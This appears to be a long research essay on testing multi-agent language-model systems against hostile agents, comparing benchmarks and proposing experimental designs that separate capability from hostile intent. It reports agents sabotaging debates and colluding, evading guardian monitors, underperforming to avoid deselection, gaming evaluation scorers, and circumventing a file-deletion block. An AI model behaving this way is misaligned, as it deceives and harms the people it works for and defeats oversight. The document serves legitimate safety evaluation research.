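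Experimenters can also weaken an adversary by accident. In the personal-assistant setting of BAD-ACTS, the printed prompts give the hostile agents a list of colleagues from the travel-agency setting, such as a recommendation agent and a ticketing agent, that do not exist in the personal-assistant setting. If Nöther and colleagues used the prompts as printed, this may have lowered the adversaries' success. They suggest that the setting's centralised structure made it safer for most of the models, but the software company is also centralised and was often among the easiest to attack. A manipulation check, which tests whether the simulated adversary behaved as an adversary, could catch many of these problems.

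### When attacker and target share a model

The results of BAD-ACTS and MADBench appear to conflict on whether better models make a system safer. In BAD-ACTS, the attack success rate was higher with the larger model of each pair, rising from 68% with Llama 8B to 82% with Llama 70B, and from 62% with GPT-4o-mini to 76% with GPT-4.1. In MADBench, with three colluding agents, the rate fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra.

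Neither result shows how the strength of the attacker matters, because each change of model upgraded the attacker and its targets together. Write S(attacker, target) for the success rate of an attack. What these comparisons measure is

S(strong, strong) − S(weak, weak),

which is the sum of two effects:

[S(strong, strong) − S(weak, strong)] + [S(weak, strong) − S(weak, weak)].

The first bracket is the effect of a better attacker, and the second that of a better target. If the better attacker adds 20 percentage points and the better target removes 40, the success rate falls by 20 points. Someone who saw only that total might conclude that capable attackers are not a concern. To separate the effects, a researcher needs at least one mixed pairing, such as a weak attacker with strong targets, and neither benchmark reports one in these comparisons.

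The target also has a different task in each benchmark. In BAD-ACTS, a fellow agent has to carry out the harmful action, and an incompetent agent may fail at that just as it fails at ordinary work. Nöther and colleagues found that models that did better work were also easier to lead into harm. In MADBench, the target has to judge which answer has the better evidence, which is easier for a more competent model. A newer model may also be more likely to refuse the hostile role, which would lower the success rate in MADBench without improving the debate.

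*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) varied the attacker and the target separately, testing more than 500 pairs in which one model tried to get the other to comply with harmful requests. More capable models were better attackers. For a given target, the attack success rate followed a roughly S-shaped curve as the gap in general capability changed, and it dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

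If groups behave the same way, a weak hostile agent among strong honest ones is at the flat bottom of that curve. Its failure would then be very weak evidence about an attacker as capable as the group. But this is an extrapolation, because Panfilov and colleagues studied one model attacking another, with no other agents to warn the target or repeat the attacker's claims. General capability is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous an attacker is. The Go program that beat KataGo, for example, lost to amateurs.

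### Defences that remove the worst performer

Probably the most encouraging figure in this research comes from *Among Us*, where defended systems reached an average of 95.31% of their initial performance with a malicious model present. That figure includes performance the systems kept without any defence, so it is higher than the share of the damage that the defences repaired. The undefended systems averaged about 84%, calculated from the paper's scores with any score above the original counted as 100%. The same calculation comes close to the reported figures for the defended systems. On that basis, the defences repaired roughly 70% of the damage.

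The better defences use a supervisor, a model outside the group that rates each member's first answers and disables the members with the lowest ratings. This works well against a steered model that scores zero on mathematics, but it would also remove a weak honest model. A saboteur with a good record, like the one in the split-vote example, might remain in the group. One of the supervisors also had an unusual advantage. It appears to be the reward model whose reversed ratings trained the malicious model in the reinforcement-learning version, so the malicious model had learned to give answers that this supervisor rates badly.

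The supervisors seem to do more than stop attacks. In one method, where models give each other feedback, the group scored 64.3% on coding without a malicious model and 87.9% with a steered model and a supervisor. Removing the saboteur would at best be expected to return the group to about 64%, so the supervisor must have helped in some other way, perhaps by excluding honest specialists that were bad at coding. Yang and colleagues tested these defences only on routing and text exchange, and only against steered models and models trained with reinforcement learning.

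BAD-ACTS includes a defence aimed more directly at hostility. A guardian agent reads the messages between agents and stops the run if it judges that an agent is behaving adversarially. It reduced the attacks' success by 55% with Llama 70B but by only 27% with GPT-4.1, whose attacks still succeeded about 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 may be better at hiding its intentions, or the guardian may be worse at spotting them. The adversaries' printed prompts do not mention a guardian, so the adversaries were not told to evade one.

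### What a pass against a weak hostile agent shows

A successful attack by a weak hostile agent is informative because a more capable adversary could do the same thing. A failed attack is less informative, and even for that one adversary the evidence is limited by the sample. In one TAMAS configuration, two colluding agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in none of 50 cases. If the cases were a random sample, the true success rate of the same attack could still be about 6%, and a better attack could succeed much more often.

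A pass can still help an operator compare two versions of a system, or check that an update hasn't reopened a known weakness, as long as the adversary stays fixed. If the adversary's model changes along with the rest of the system, the test will get easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the update. A pass does not support the claim that a system resists malicious agents in general, particularly if nobody has confirmed that the hostile agent accepted its role and was able to play it.

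These four benchmarks use at most five hostile agents at a time and give them their objective by prompting, steering or training. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 capable OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, an objective that none of the benchmarks gives its adversaries.

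## How can an experiment separate capability from hostile intent?

An experiment can separate capability from hostile intent by varying each while the other stays fixed. A researcher gives a strong model and a weak model an honest objective in one run and a hostile objective in another, placing each in the same position in the same group. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for single agents in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, crossing how well a request hid its harmful purpose with how complex the task was. Agents seemed safer on more complex tasks, but only because they couldn't complete them.

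Suppose the four runs give these error rates for the whole group (the numbers are invented):

| Agent under study | Honest | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 48% |
| Weak | 22% | 26% |

Write E(capability, objective) for the error rate in each cell. The design then gives four quantities:

- Capability effect among honest agents: E(weak, honest) − E(strong, honest) = 22 − 10 = 12 points.
- Intent effect for a strong agent: E(strong, hostile) − E(strong, honest) = 48 − 10 = 38 points.
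- Intent effect for a weak agent: E(weak, hostile) − E(weak, honest) = 26 − 22 = 4 points.
- Interaction, the difference between the two intent effects: 38 − 4 = 34 points.

A benchmark that labels the weak honest agent "malicious" would report 12 points of harm, less than a third of what a strong adversary causes. Giving the weak agent a hostile prompt barely improves the test. It raises the group's error to 16 points above the baseline, but 12 of those points come from the agent's weakness and only 4 from its intent. Averaging the intent effects for the weak and strong agents gives 21 points, which isn't accurate for either one.

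No simple correction can fix the benchmark, because capability and intent interact. Weakness raises the error rate by 12 points among honest agents but lowers it by 22 points among hostile ones, since a weak agent is worse at sabotage. A real system may not show this pattern. If an attack takes no skill, such as claiming full confidence under CP-WBFT, a weak liar may do as much damage as a strong one, so a researcher has to test each combination of capability and intent.

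### Keeping everything else fixed

All four agents should be tested with the same defenders, the honest agents they could help or mislead. They should also have the same position in the network, because position alone can determine whether a group recovers from errors, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' star networks.

Prompts are harder to match. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) contains a fairly close match. Both agents read the others' views and reply in the same format, with a reason and a single letter. The honest prompt asks for an accurate answer, while the hostile one names a wrong option and instructs the agent to convince the others of it. But the hostile agent also has a different persona, "a master of deception and sophistry", and only it receives an answer in advance. Either difference could affect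 how persuasive it is.

The "adversarial" prompt in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) presents an answer as an authoritative reference and asks the agent to explain it as its own view, but gives the agent no hostile aim. An agent that follows this prompt may be honest but misinformed. An honest agent with a false reference would be a useful extra condition in the crossed design. If it does as much damage as a hostile agent with the same wrong answer, the damage comes from the confident error rather than the hostile objective.

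The experiment also needs to control for message length, because messages can differ in length even under a shared limit. An honest agent may show a page of working while a hostile one asserts its answer in two sentences. The experimenter can ask both for about the same length and then check that they complied.

Finally, the hostile agents' goal has to match the harm the experiment measures. Liu and colleagues kept the number of hostile agents fixed and varied only their goal. Agents that aimed to change the answer succeeded on 28% of questions, while agents with other goals changed it on only 2% to 4%. Agents that aimed to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, but they would have looked nearly harmless if the experiment had scored only answers.

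### Debates that differ in one agent

Perhaps the closest published experiment appears in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, June 2026). In its debates, three agents first answer alone and then revise four times after reading one another's answers. The main test was MATH-hard, 262 of the harder problems from MATH. Two defenders always ran Llama-3.1-70B. The third agent was another Llama in the baseline and an honest or hostile gpt-oss-120b in the other groups. The hostile agent received a plausible wrong answer, made by altering the right one, and had to commit to it, argue for it briefly and not check it.

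The harmful-revision rate is the share of the defenders' answer changes that end in a wrong answer. Nilayam and colleagues measured it after the first exchange.

| Third agent | Answers changed | Harmful-revision rate | Defenders right after one exchange | Defenders right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honest | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss, honest | 42.2% | 35.2% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
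| gpt-oss, hostile | 44.2% | 90.0% | 34.2% | 21.8% |

The paper derives three quantities from the harmful-revision rate. The honest bonus is how much an honest gpt-oss lowers the rate, 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points. The adversarial penalty is how much a hostile one raises it, 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points. Their sum, the replacement cost, is the 54.8-point increase when the hostile agent replaces the honest one. In the crossed design, this is the intent effect for a strong agent.

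They also ask how sure an operator must be of a new agent's honesty before adding it. If the agent is hostile with probability q, the expected harmful-revision rate is

(1 − q) × 35.2 + q × 90.0.

This is below the baseline of 89.1 when q is less than 53.9 / 54.8, or about 0.98. Taken literally, this result implies that an operator should add an agent, even one that is 97% likely to be a saboteur.

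The last column of the table shows why that would be a bad idea. With the hostile agent, the defenders' final accuracy was about half the baseline. The harmful-revision rate doesn't reflect this drop because it ignores how often agents change their answers. Llama agents debating among themselves rarely changed an answer, but nearly every change was for the worse. Adding the hostile agent didn't alter that proportion, but it made changes far more common, so harmful changes rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all the defenders' answers. The rate also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as harmful, although such a switch doesn't lower the group's accuracy.

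Repeating the break-even calculation with final accuracy gives a threshold of (71.1 − 41.8) / (71.1 − 21.8), or about 0.59. For a group of small models on GSM8K, using final accuracy lowers the threshold from 0.77 to 0.34. These figures treat losing a right answer as no worse than missing a correction, so a cautious operator would want a lower threshold. Nilayam and colleagues note the same assumption in their own calculation.

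### The same-model adversary

Nilayam and colleagues also tested a same-model adversary, which runs on the same model as the honest agents. Making one of three honest Llama agents hostile does not change its capability, so greater capability cannot explain the damage.

Here the harmful-revision rate fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.2%. They therefore introduced the flip rate, which is the share of problems initially answered correctly by all honest agents on which at least one of those agents ends up wrong. This rose from 13.6% to 30.8%. Because the flip rate compares correct initial answers with the answers at the end of the debate, it detects damage whether or not most changes were already harmful.

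*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already used this method in three-agent debates. The adversary ran on the same model as the rest of the group, and was given a wrong answer and reminded each round to keep it. In groups running GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 20 to 30 points between the first and last rounds on all four tests. In groups running GPT-4o, it changed by between −6 and +9 points. As with BAD-ACTS, a better model improves both the attacker and its targets, so a same-model adversary can show the effect of hostile intent at one level of capability but not how that effect grows with capability. Wang and Mannby applied the same idea to the victim with their same-tier sub-agents.

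The June experiments do contain enough to fill in a crossed design, if Llama counts as the weak model and gpt-oss as the strong one. These are the defenders' accuracies after the first exchange:

| Third agent | Honest | Hostile | Intent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 40.6% | 1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8% | 34.2% | 35.6 points |

The rows come from separate analyses with somewhat different sets of answers, though the Llama baseline is almost identical in both (42.1% and 42.0%). The interaction is about 34 points. Most of the 35.6-point drop is help that the group no longer receives, since the defenders end only 7.8 points below the baseline. A crossed experiment should report both figures, because an operator who loses a trusted expert to an attacker faces the full 35.6-point drop, while one who admits an unknown agent to a working group risks a drop of 7.8 points.

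The design still lacks cells with a third agent weaker than the defenders, the kind that benchmarks use in place of an adversary. In every group where the added agent ran a different model, it was more capable than the defenders. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, includes weaker agents among its nine pairings of defenders and third agents on mathematics. In three pairings the third agent was less accurate than the defenders, and it raised their accuracy by about half a point on average whether it was honest or hostile. In the other six, an honest agent raised accuracy by 9.6 points and a hostile one lowered it by 4.8. The intent effect, the difference between the honest and hostile results, was about zero for weaker agents and 14.4 points for stronger ones. But no set of defenders faced both a weaker and a stronger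 agent on the same test, so differences between the defenders may explain part of the contrast.

The follow-up tests all four combinations of model and intent with the same defenders only on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. Two Gemma-3-12B defenders debated 300 questions with a third agent, which was honest or hostile and ran either Gemma or Qwen-7B, a model about 11 points less accurate. Compared with debates among three honest Gemmas, the rate at which defenders abandoned right answers after the first exchange was 8.5 points higher with a hostile Gemma, 2.7 with a hostile Qwen and 9.3 with an honest Qwen.

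With the honest weak agent, the defenders corrected wrong answers more often, by 9.7 points, and their overall accuracy rose by about a point. A benchmark that counts only changes from right to wrong would miss those corrections and rank this agent as the worst attacker. Perhaps Qwen's own mistakes were more convincing than the wrong answers it was given as a saboteur. By the end of the debate, the defenders had lost 9.5 points of accuracy with the hostile Gemma and 4.5 with the hostile Qwen. This was a single run with one pair of models, so the order of the effects matters more than their exact sizes.

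Two features of these experiments limit what they can show about capability. First, the hostile agents in the follow-up receive both the right answer and a wrong one to defend, so a weak model can sabotage a problem without being able to solve it, and the experiment mainly compares how well the models argue. Second, changing the model changes style as well as ability. Nilayam and colleagues partly address this by pairing small Qwen defenders with a larger Qwen model, but the larger model plays only an honest role.

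### Injecting errors at a set rate

Researchers can also insert the errors themselves instead of relying on a model to carry out the sabotage. AutoInject, a method from Huang and colleagues, sets what share of an agent's messages contain errors and how much of each of those messages is wrong. The agent's model, prompt and position stay the same. A hostile instruction doesn't give experimenters this control, because the agent may make many errors or none.

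Injection is useful as a control for a hostile instruction. Huang and colleagues ran both, and these are the average falls in performance:

| Groups running | Injected errors | Hostile instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 18.2% |

GPT-3.5 wrote the injected errors in both rows, so their source stayed the same when the group was upgraded. The harm from injected errors hardly changed, while the harm from hostile agents grew by nearly 7 points. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 agents tended to forget the hostile role and correct their errors when others asked, whereas GPT-4o agents kept to it. The number and kind of errors also differed between the two methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of intent. But a test that used only injection would not have shown that a more capable saboteur does more damage.

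An agent remains honest after an error is injected into its work, and it will help repair the damage. In one case, AutoInject added a mistake to a Fibonacci program that already contained another. A second agent pointed out the new mistake, and the first agent then fixed both. In one debate system running GPT-3.5, injected errors improved performance at judging texts by up to 12.1%. Three systems also wrote better code when 60% of the lines in a faulty message were wrong than when 40% were, because the errors became easier to notice.

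A saboteur can hide an error. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a code comment falsely claimed that a bug had been fixed, and the other agents accepted it. An experimenter could inject such a comment, but would have to think of it first. An adversary can also choose when to introduce an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes random errors from an attack in which the adversary chooses the error's content, its timing and the agent that introduces it. Some sabotage contains no error to inject. In an example from *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a malicious agent appears to cooperate while steering the discussion from the user's coding problem to a side task.

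### Manipulation checks

Each hostile agent in the crossed design should pass at least these manipulation checks:

- It answers correctly when asked to. The experimenter gives the same model the same questions with an honest prompt, and confirms that the strong agent does better than the weak one.
- It commits to the wrong answer when hostile. It gives the answer it was assigned, and still gives it in later rounds.
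- It does not refuse, either openly or by producing something useless.

The first check identifies a model that hostile training has broken. If the adversary was made by steering or training, the experimenter has to run this check on the altered model, because the original may be far more capable.

A wrong answer alone does not show that an agent was pursuing a hostile objective. Nilayam and colleagues sometimes restrict their analysis to problems on which the hostile agent's first answer was readable and incorrect. An honest Gemma-2B would also pass that filter on many GSM8K problems, because it got only 61% right in a small test. The weaker the model, the less a wrong answer shows about its objective. It is better evidence if the agent gives the specific answer it was assigned, because an honest agent would rarely give that answer by chance when many answers are possible.

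The follow-up shows that a difference in compliance can look like a difference in capability. With Qwen-7B defenders, a hostile gpt-oss-120b kept to its wrong answers on 99.75% of problems, but a hostile Gemma-3-12B did so on only 68.54%. Switching the third agent from honest to hostile lowered the defenders' final accuracy by 27.6 points with gpt-oss and 19.0 with Gemma. When Nilayam and colleagues counted only the problems on which the adversary gave wrong answers throughout, the drops were 27.9 and 24.7 points, and the gap between the two models shrank from 8.6 points to 3.2.

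When a model told to defend wrong answers doesn't always do so, researchers can analyse every run or only those in which it complied. Clinical researchers face the same choice when patients don't take their medicine, and call the two methods intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis. Including every run understates what a committed saboteur would do, but keeping only the compliant runs may select unusual questions, such as those on which a wrong answer is easy for the model to defend. Reporting both results, with the compliance rate, lets readers see how much the choice matters.

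A model playing the adversary can fail without openly refusing. When Nilayam and colleagues gave the hostile role to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it produced no readable first answer in 189 of 786 runs, each time using up its whole token allowance. In about half of these runs, it never settled on the assigned answer and kept rechecking the problem. An agent can also object and still comply. Kavathekar and colleagues describe one that flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then went ahead. The check should therefore record both what the agent did and any objections it raised.

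### How many questions, and how many runs

The number of questions an experiment needs depends on which effect it is meant to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% significance level, which is the usual standard. The calculations use the invented error rates and assume that each cell uses different questions.

| Effect | Size | Questions per cell |
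|---|---|---|
| Intent, strong agent | 38 points | about 20 |
| Interaction | 34 points | about 50 |
| Capability, honest agents | 12 points | about 140 |
| Intent, weak agent | 4 points | about 1,800 |

The danger from a strong adversary is easy to detect, so having few questions is a poor reason to leave that adversary out. Small experiments with weak hostile agents will often miss a real effect.

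Using the same questions in every cell helps, because hard questions then count equally against each agent. Suppose that making the weak agent hostile causes the group to fail on 6% of questions it would have got right and succeed on 2% it would have got wrong. The net effect is still 4 points, but about 400 questions are now enough to detect it.

Running each question several times also helps, but three runs of one question provide less information than single runs of three different questions. Nilayam and colleagues report one pairing in which defenders corrected a wrong answer 14.7% of the time when the third agent had the right one. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% interval of 9.4% to 22.2%, while resampling whole questions, which keeps repeated runs together, gives 2.6% to 29.6%. The June intervals treat repeated runs as separate observations, so they are probably too narrow,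 but the rise in the Llama flip rate is large enough that it would probably still hold with wider ones.

Repeated runs of the same group also show how much its answers vary by chance. In debates among three GPT-4.1 agents, making one agent hostile did not change the number of correct final answers, because 78 answers changed from right to wrong and another 78 from wrong to right. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that the adversary kept some debates stuck on wrong answers and stopped others from abandoning right ones. They may be right, but two runs of the honest group might also differ on that many answers. Nilayam and colleagues ran each group three times, so comparing the honest runs with one another would show how much of the change is noise.

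### Letting the adversary adapt

A fixed hostile prompt simulates an attacker who has never seen the defence. *Debate to Deceive* (2026), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, tested a version of its attack that could not adapt its strategy. This version worked fairly well against undefended systems but much less well once defences were in place. An experimenter who tested only this version would have overestimated the defences.

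Even modest effort can strengthen an attack. Amayuelas and colleagues had the adversary write several arguments and let another model choose the most convincing. This lowered the group's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about another 7 points with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The effect may depend on how easily the defenders can check an argument. Nilayam and colleagues varied the hostile message on mathematics problems from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. The flip rate showed no steady trend (7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%), though each test used only 100 problems.

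A fair procedure gives the strong and weak adversaries the same number of attempts to improve their attack against each defence. They practise on one set of questions, and the experimenter then fixes each attack and measures it on another set. If the strong agent learns more from its attempts, the interaction will be larger than it was with a fixed prompt. That increase would reflect capability, so the experimenter should report the figures from before and after practice.

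### The cost, and the smallest useful design

Running four cells with a capable model costs more than using one cheap model as the adversary. A three-agent debate with five rounds of answers takes 15 model calls per question, so four such debates take 60. A small research group therefore has a good reason to look for a cheaper option.

The experimenter can avoid many of the model calls, however. The defenders' first answers do not depend on the third agent, so the experimenter can generate them once and reuse them in every cell. If the test stops after the first exchange, the whole crossed design needs 14 calls: 2 for those first answers, 4 for the answers of the four third agents, and 8 for the defenders' revisions. A single full debate needs 15. Starting every cell from identical answers also removes a source of noise.

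The smallest design that separates capability from intent has three cells: strong honest, weak honest and strong hostile. It takes 11 calls per question and measures both the effect of capability among honest agents (12 points in the invented example) and the effect of hostile intent for a strong agent (38 points). A benchmark that already compares strong and weak honest agents needs to add only the strong hostile cell. If the claim is only about sabotage, it is enough to compare a same-model adversary with an honest agent on that model, which takes 8 calls per question, because capability does not vary.

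The three-cell design cannot show the interaction between capability and intent, so it cannot justify later substituting a weak hostile agent for a strong one. Stopping after one exchange can also understate the damage. The hostile gpt-oss agent had pushed the Llama defenders 7.8 points below their baseline after the first exchange, but 20 points below it by the end. An experimenter who can run only a few full debates should use the strong agent in both its honest and hostile conditions, on a random sample of the questions.

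## Can a single failure be classed as inability or strategy?

A single failure can sometimes be classed as inability and, more rarely, as strategy, but often the evidence fits both. In a crossed design, the experimenter knows which agents are hostile because they assigned the objectives. An operator reading the log of a finished run does not know this. Suppose one of seven agents answered 30% to the discount problem and argued for it, and the group followed. The log would look the same whether the agent was unable to do the sum, misunderstood the question, or wanted the group to fail.

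Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows how to do, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, partly because people who know a language still produce broken sentences when they are tired or distracted. A correct answer shows that an agent can do the task, unless it was a lucky guess, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the agent can't, because a confusing prompt or a different objective could have kept it from using an ability it has.

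### Changing the conditions

The simplest check is to give the agent the same question without the other agents. If it keeps failing, inability is the natural explanation, although even 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%. If it succeeds, something about the original run made the difference.

An agent that succeeds alone but fails in a group need not have a hostile objective. In the debates that Wynn and colleagues ran, honest agents often abandoned right answers after reading wrong ones. A better check than testing the agent alone is to replay the log up to its turn and remove one thing at a time, such as the other agents' arguments. The operator can also put an honest copy of the same model in the agent's place. If the copy makes the same mistake from the same point, a hostile objective isn't needed to explain the failure.

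Another check is to change what the agent stands to gain or lose. An agent's ability to work out 28% shouldn't depend on who benefits from the answer. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which some models did worse when a high score would have made them less likely to be selected for further development and deployment. Inability doesn't easily explain such a drop if the questions are equally hard.

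However, changing the incentive also changes the prompt, and honest agents can be sensitive to wording, as Berdoz and colleagues found when they added a false warning about malicious agents. Evaluators therefore have to compare the incentive with other additions to the prompt that are unrelated to the agent's interests. Finding no effect is also weak evidence, since the agent may ignore what the prompt promises.

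A post on the forum LessWrong, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes but does not run two tests for innocent causes of failure. One repeats the important information just before the agent decides. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information during a long task. The other gives the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, in case it failed because it never looked. The post attributes failures that persist in both tests to the model's values. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent that misunderstands the task could also fail both times. A reminder might also change the behaviour of an agent that had forgotten nothing.

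### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Rerunning the agent many times from the same point shows whether it keeps making the same error. Statisticians split a predictor's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers spread around their average. For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Let y be the right answer, f the answer on one run, and f̄ the average of f over all runs. The split is then

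E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²,

where E is the average over runs and ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences.

Suppose the answer choices in the discount problem are 28%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the agent picks the correct answer, 28%, four times and 30% six times. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so the squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72. The table compares this with two other patterns.

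| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 6 on 30% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 right, 2 on each wrong option | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 10 on 30% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

One would expect the bottom row from a hostile agent committed to 30%, but also from an honest agent that mistakenly adds 20 and 10 every time. A consistent error doesn't prove intent, because an agent can repeat a misunderstanding as reliably as it can follow a plan.

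Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this kind of split to models current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question on tests of science, general knowledge, software repair and attitudes relevant to safety. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, as in the last column of the table.

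The variance share rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every task. Long reasoning might simply reflect a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's answers at the median length. The longer answers had a clearly higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models, the variance share fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

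Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged. An operator can therefore reduce scattered errors by running an agent several times and combining the results, but this won't remove an error that repeats, whatever its cause.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They suggest putting relatively more effort into preventing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training objective. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

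Critics dispute how much the results show about goals. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias that reflects what a model tends to pursue. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. But the smallest models had a large bias because they could not follow the procedure, which nobody would call misalignment. RobertM adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

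In the comments on RobertM's post, the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model and agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They also argued that a deceptive schemer would fit their framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want. Even if that is true, a large bias doesn't show that a model is scheming, because the bias may also come from a gap in knowledge.

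*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions rather than the models. Grouping each question's answers by length does not rule this out.

The measure also depends on what the experimenter records. For software repair, Hägele and colleagues recorded whether the program passed each test. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so variance's share of the error is p. If an agent never passes, that share is zero and its errors look entirely systematic, even if it writes a different faulty program every time. An operator can tell whether an error repeats by comparing the faulty programs.

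### Errors where they matter most

An agent's other answers may show whether its errors cluster where they do the most damage. Suppose it answered 30 questions, 10 of which decided a vote, and made all six of its errors on those 10. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,800.

But honest errors don't fall at random, since questions that divide a group are often hard. If an honest copy of the same model had a 50% chance of getting each of the ten deciding questions wrong, it would make six or more errors on them about 38% of the time, so the pattern would no longer be suspicious. The operator also needs to decide which questions matter before looking at the errors, because almost any set of errors can look targeted if the questions are chosen afterwards.

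### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these reasoning traces to classify the failures of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. A failure is a general mistake if the agent understands what the user wants but slips, for example by clicking Delete when it means to click Save. It is an "unintended behavior" if the agent deliberately works towards an unsafe result that the user did not want.

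In the main example, a user asks for an account with restricted access. The agent deliberately changes the login settings for the whole machine, which makes the machine less secure, but only because it wrongly believes that the task requires the change. Its objective is still to do what the user asked. The scheme therefore separates slips from deliberate actions, and an honest agent can produce either.

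Jones and colleagues built a program to find such failures. It rewords harmless instructions, checks what the agent does and tries again, up to ten times. The table shows how often this produced harmful behaviour, as a percentage of the reworded instructions they started from.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
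| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often the agents cause harm in ordinary use. Operator's figures are also more likely to include general mistakes, because Operator doesn't display its reasoning and the automatic evaluator had to judge it by its actions.

Three researchers checked a sample of the evaluator's decisions by majority vote. They confirmed 79.5% of the failures it had flagged and agreed with it on 98% of 50 runs it had judged harmless. Jones and colleagues call the first figure a true positive rate, but it is the share of flagged cases that people confirmed. To confirm a case, the researchers had to accept the evaluator's account of the actions, the harm, the user's intent and the agent's reasoning, so the figure doesn't separately measure how well the evaluator distinguished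 slips from deliberate actions. Agreement was lower in some of the most serious cases. In one set of operating-system tasks, the evaluator found that 93.3% of the starting instructions led to harmful behaviour by Opus, and human checking reduced this to 56.7%.

Jones and colleagues describe reasoning traces as an "imperfect proxy" for an agent's goals, since a trace may not reflect the process that produced the action. This problem may be getting worse, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces were less monitorable than before. A trace that sounds like scheming therefore does not prove that the agent was scheming, and the lack of a plan in a trace is only weak evidence that it was not.

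Traces are more useful for ruling out particular explanations of a failure. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, OpenAI's Codex wrote a file after its reasoning trace included a statement that it had read-only access. If the trace is genuine, ignorance of the restriction is an unlikely explanation, but Codex may still have been trying to finish the user's task.

### Defaulting to ordinary error

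Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to classify failures from screenshots and shared conversations that users posted on X. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to "default to mundane error" when it could not tell scheming from a mistake. A post could score 5 only if scheming or something related to it was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error.

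Of 183,420 posts that passed an initial screening, 895 scored at least 5. They described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Most of these, 516, scored the minimum of 5, while one scored 8 and none scored 9. A post could qualify by showing either misaligned or covert behaviour without the other, so the total is not a count of schemes.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited capability may better explain some of the worst incidents. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. A misunderstanding would explain that. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for another case, in which an agent recognised a block on deleting files and found another way to delete them, although even this agent may have been trying only to finish its task.

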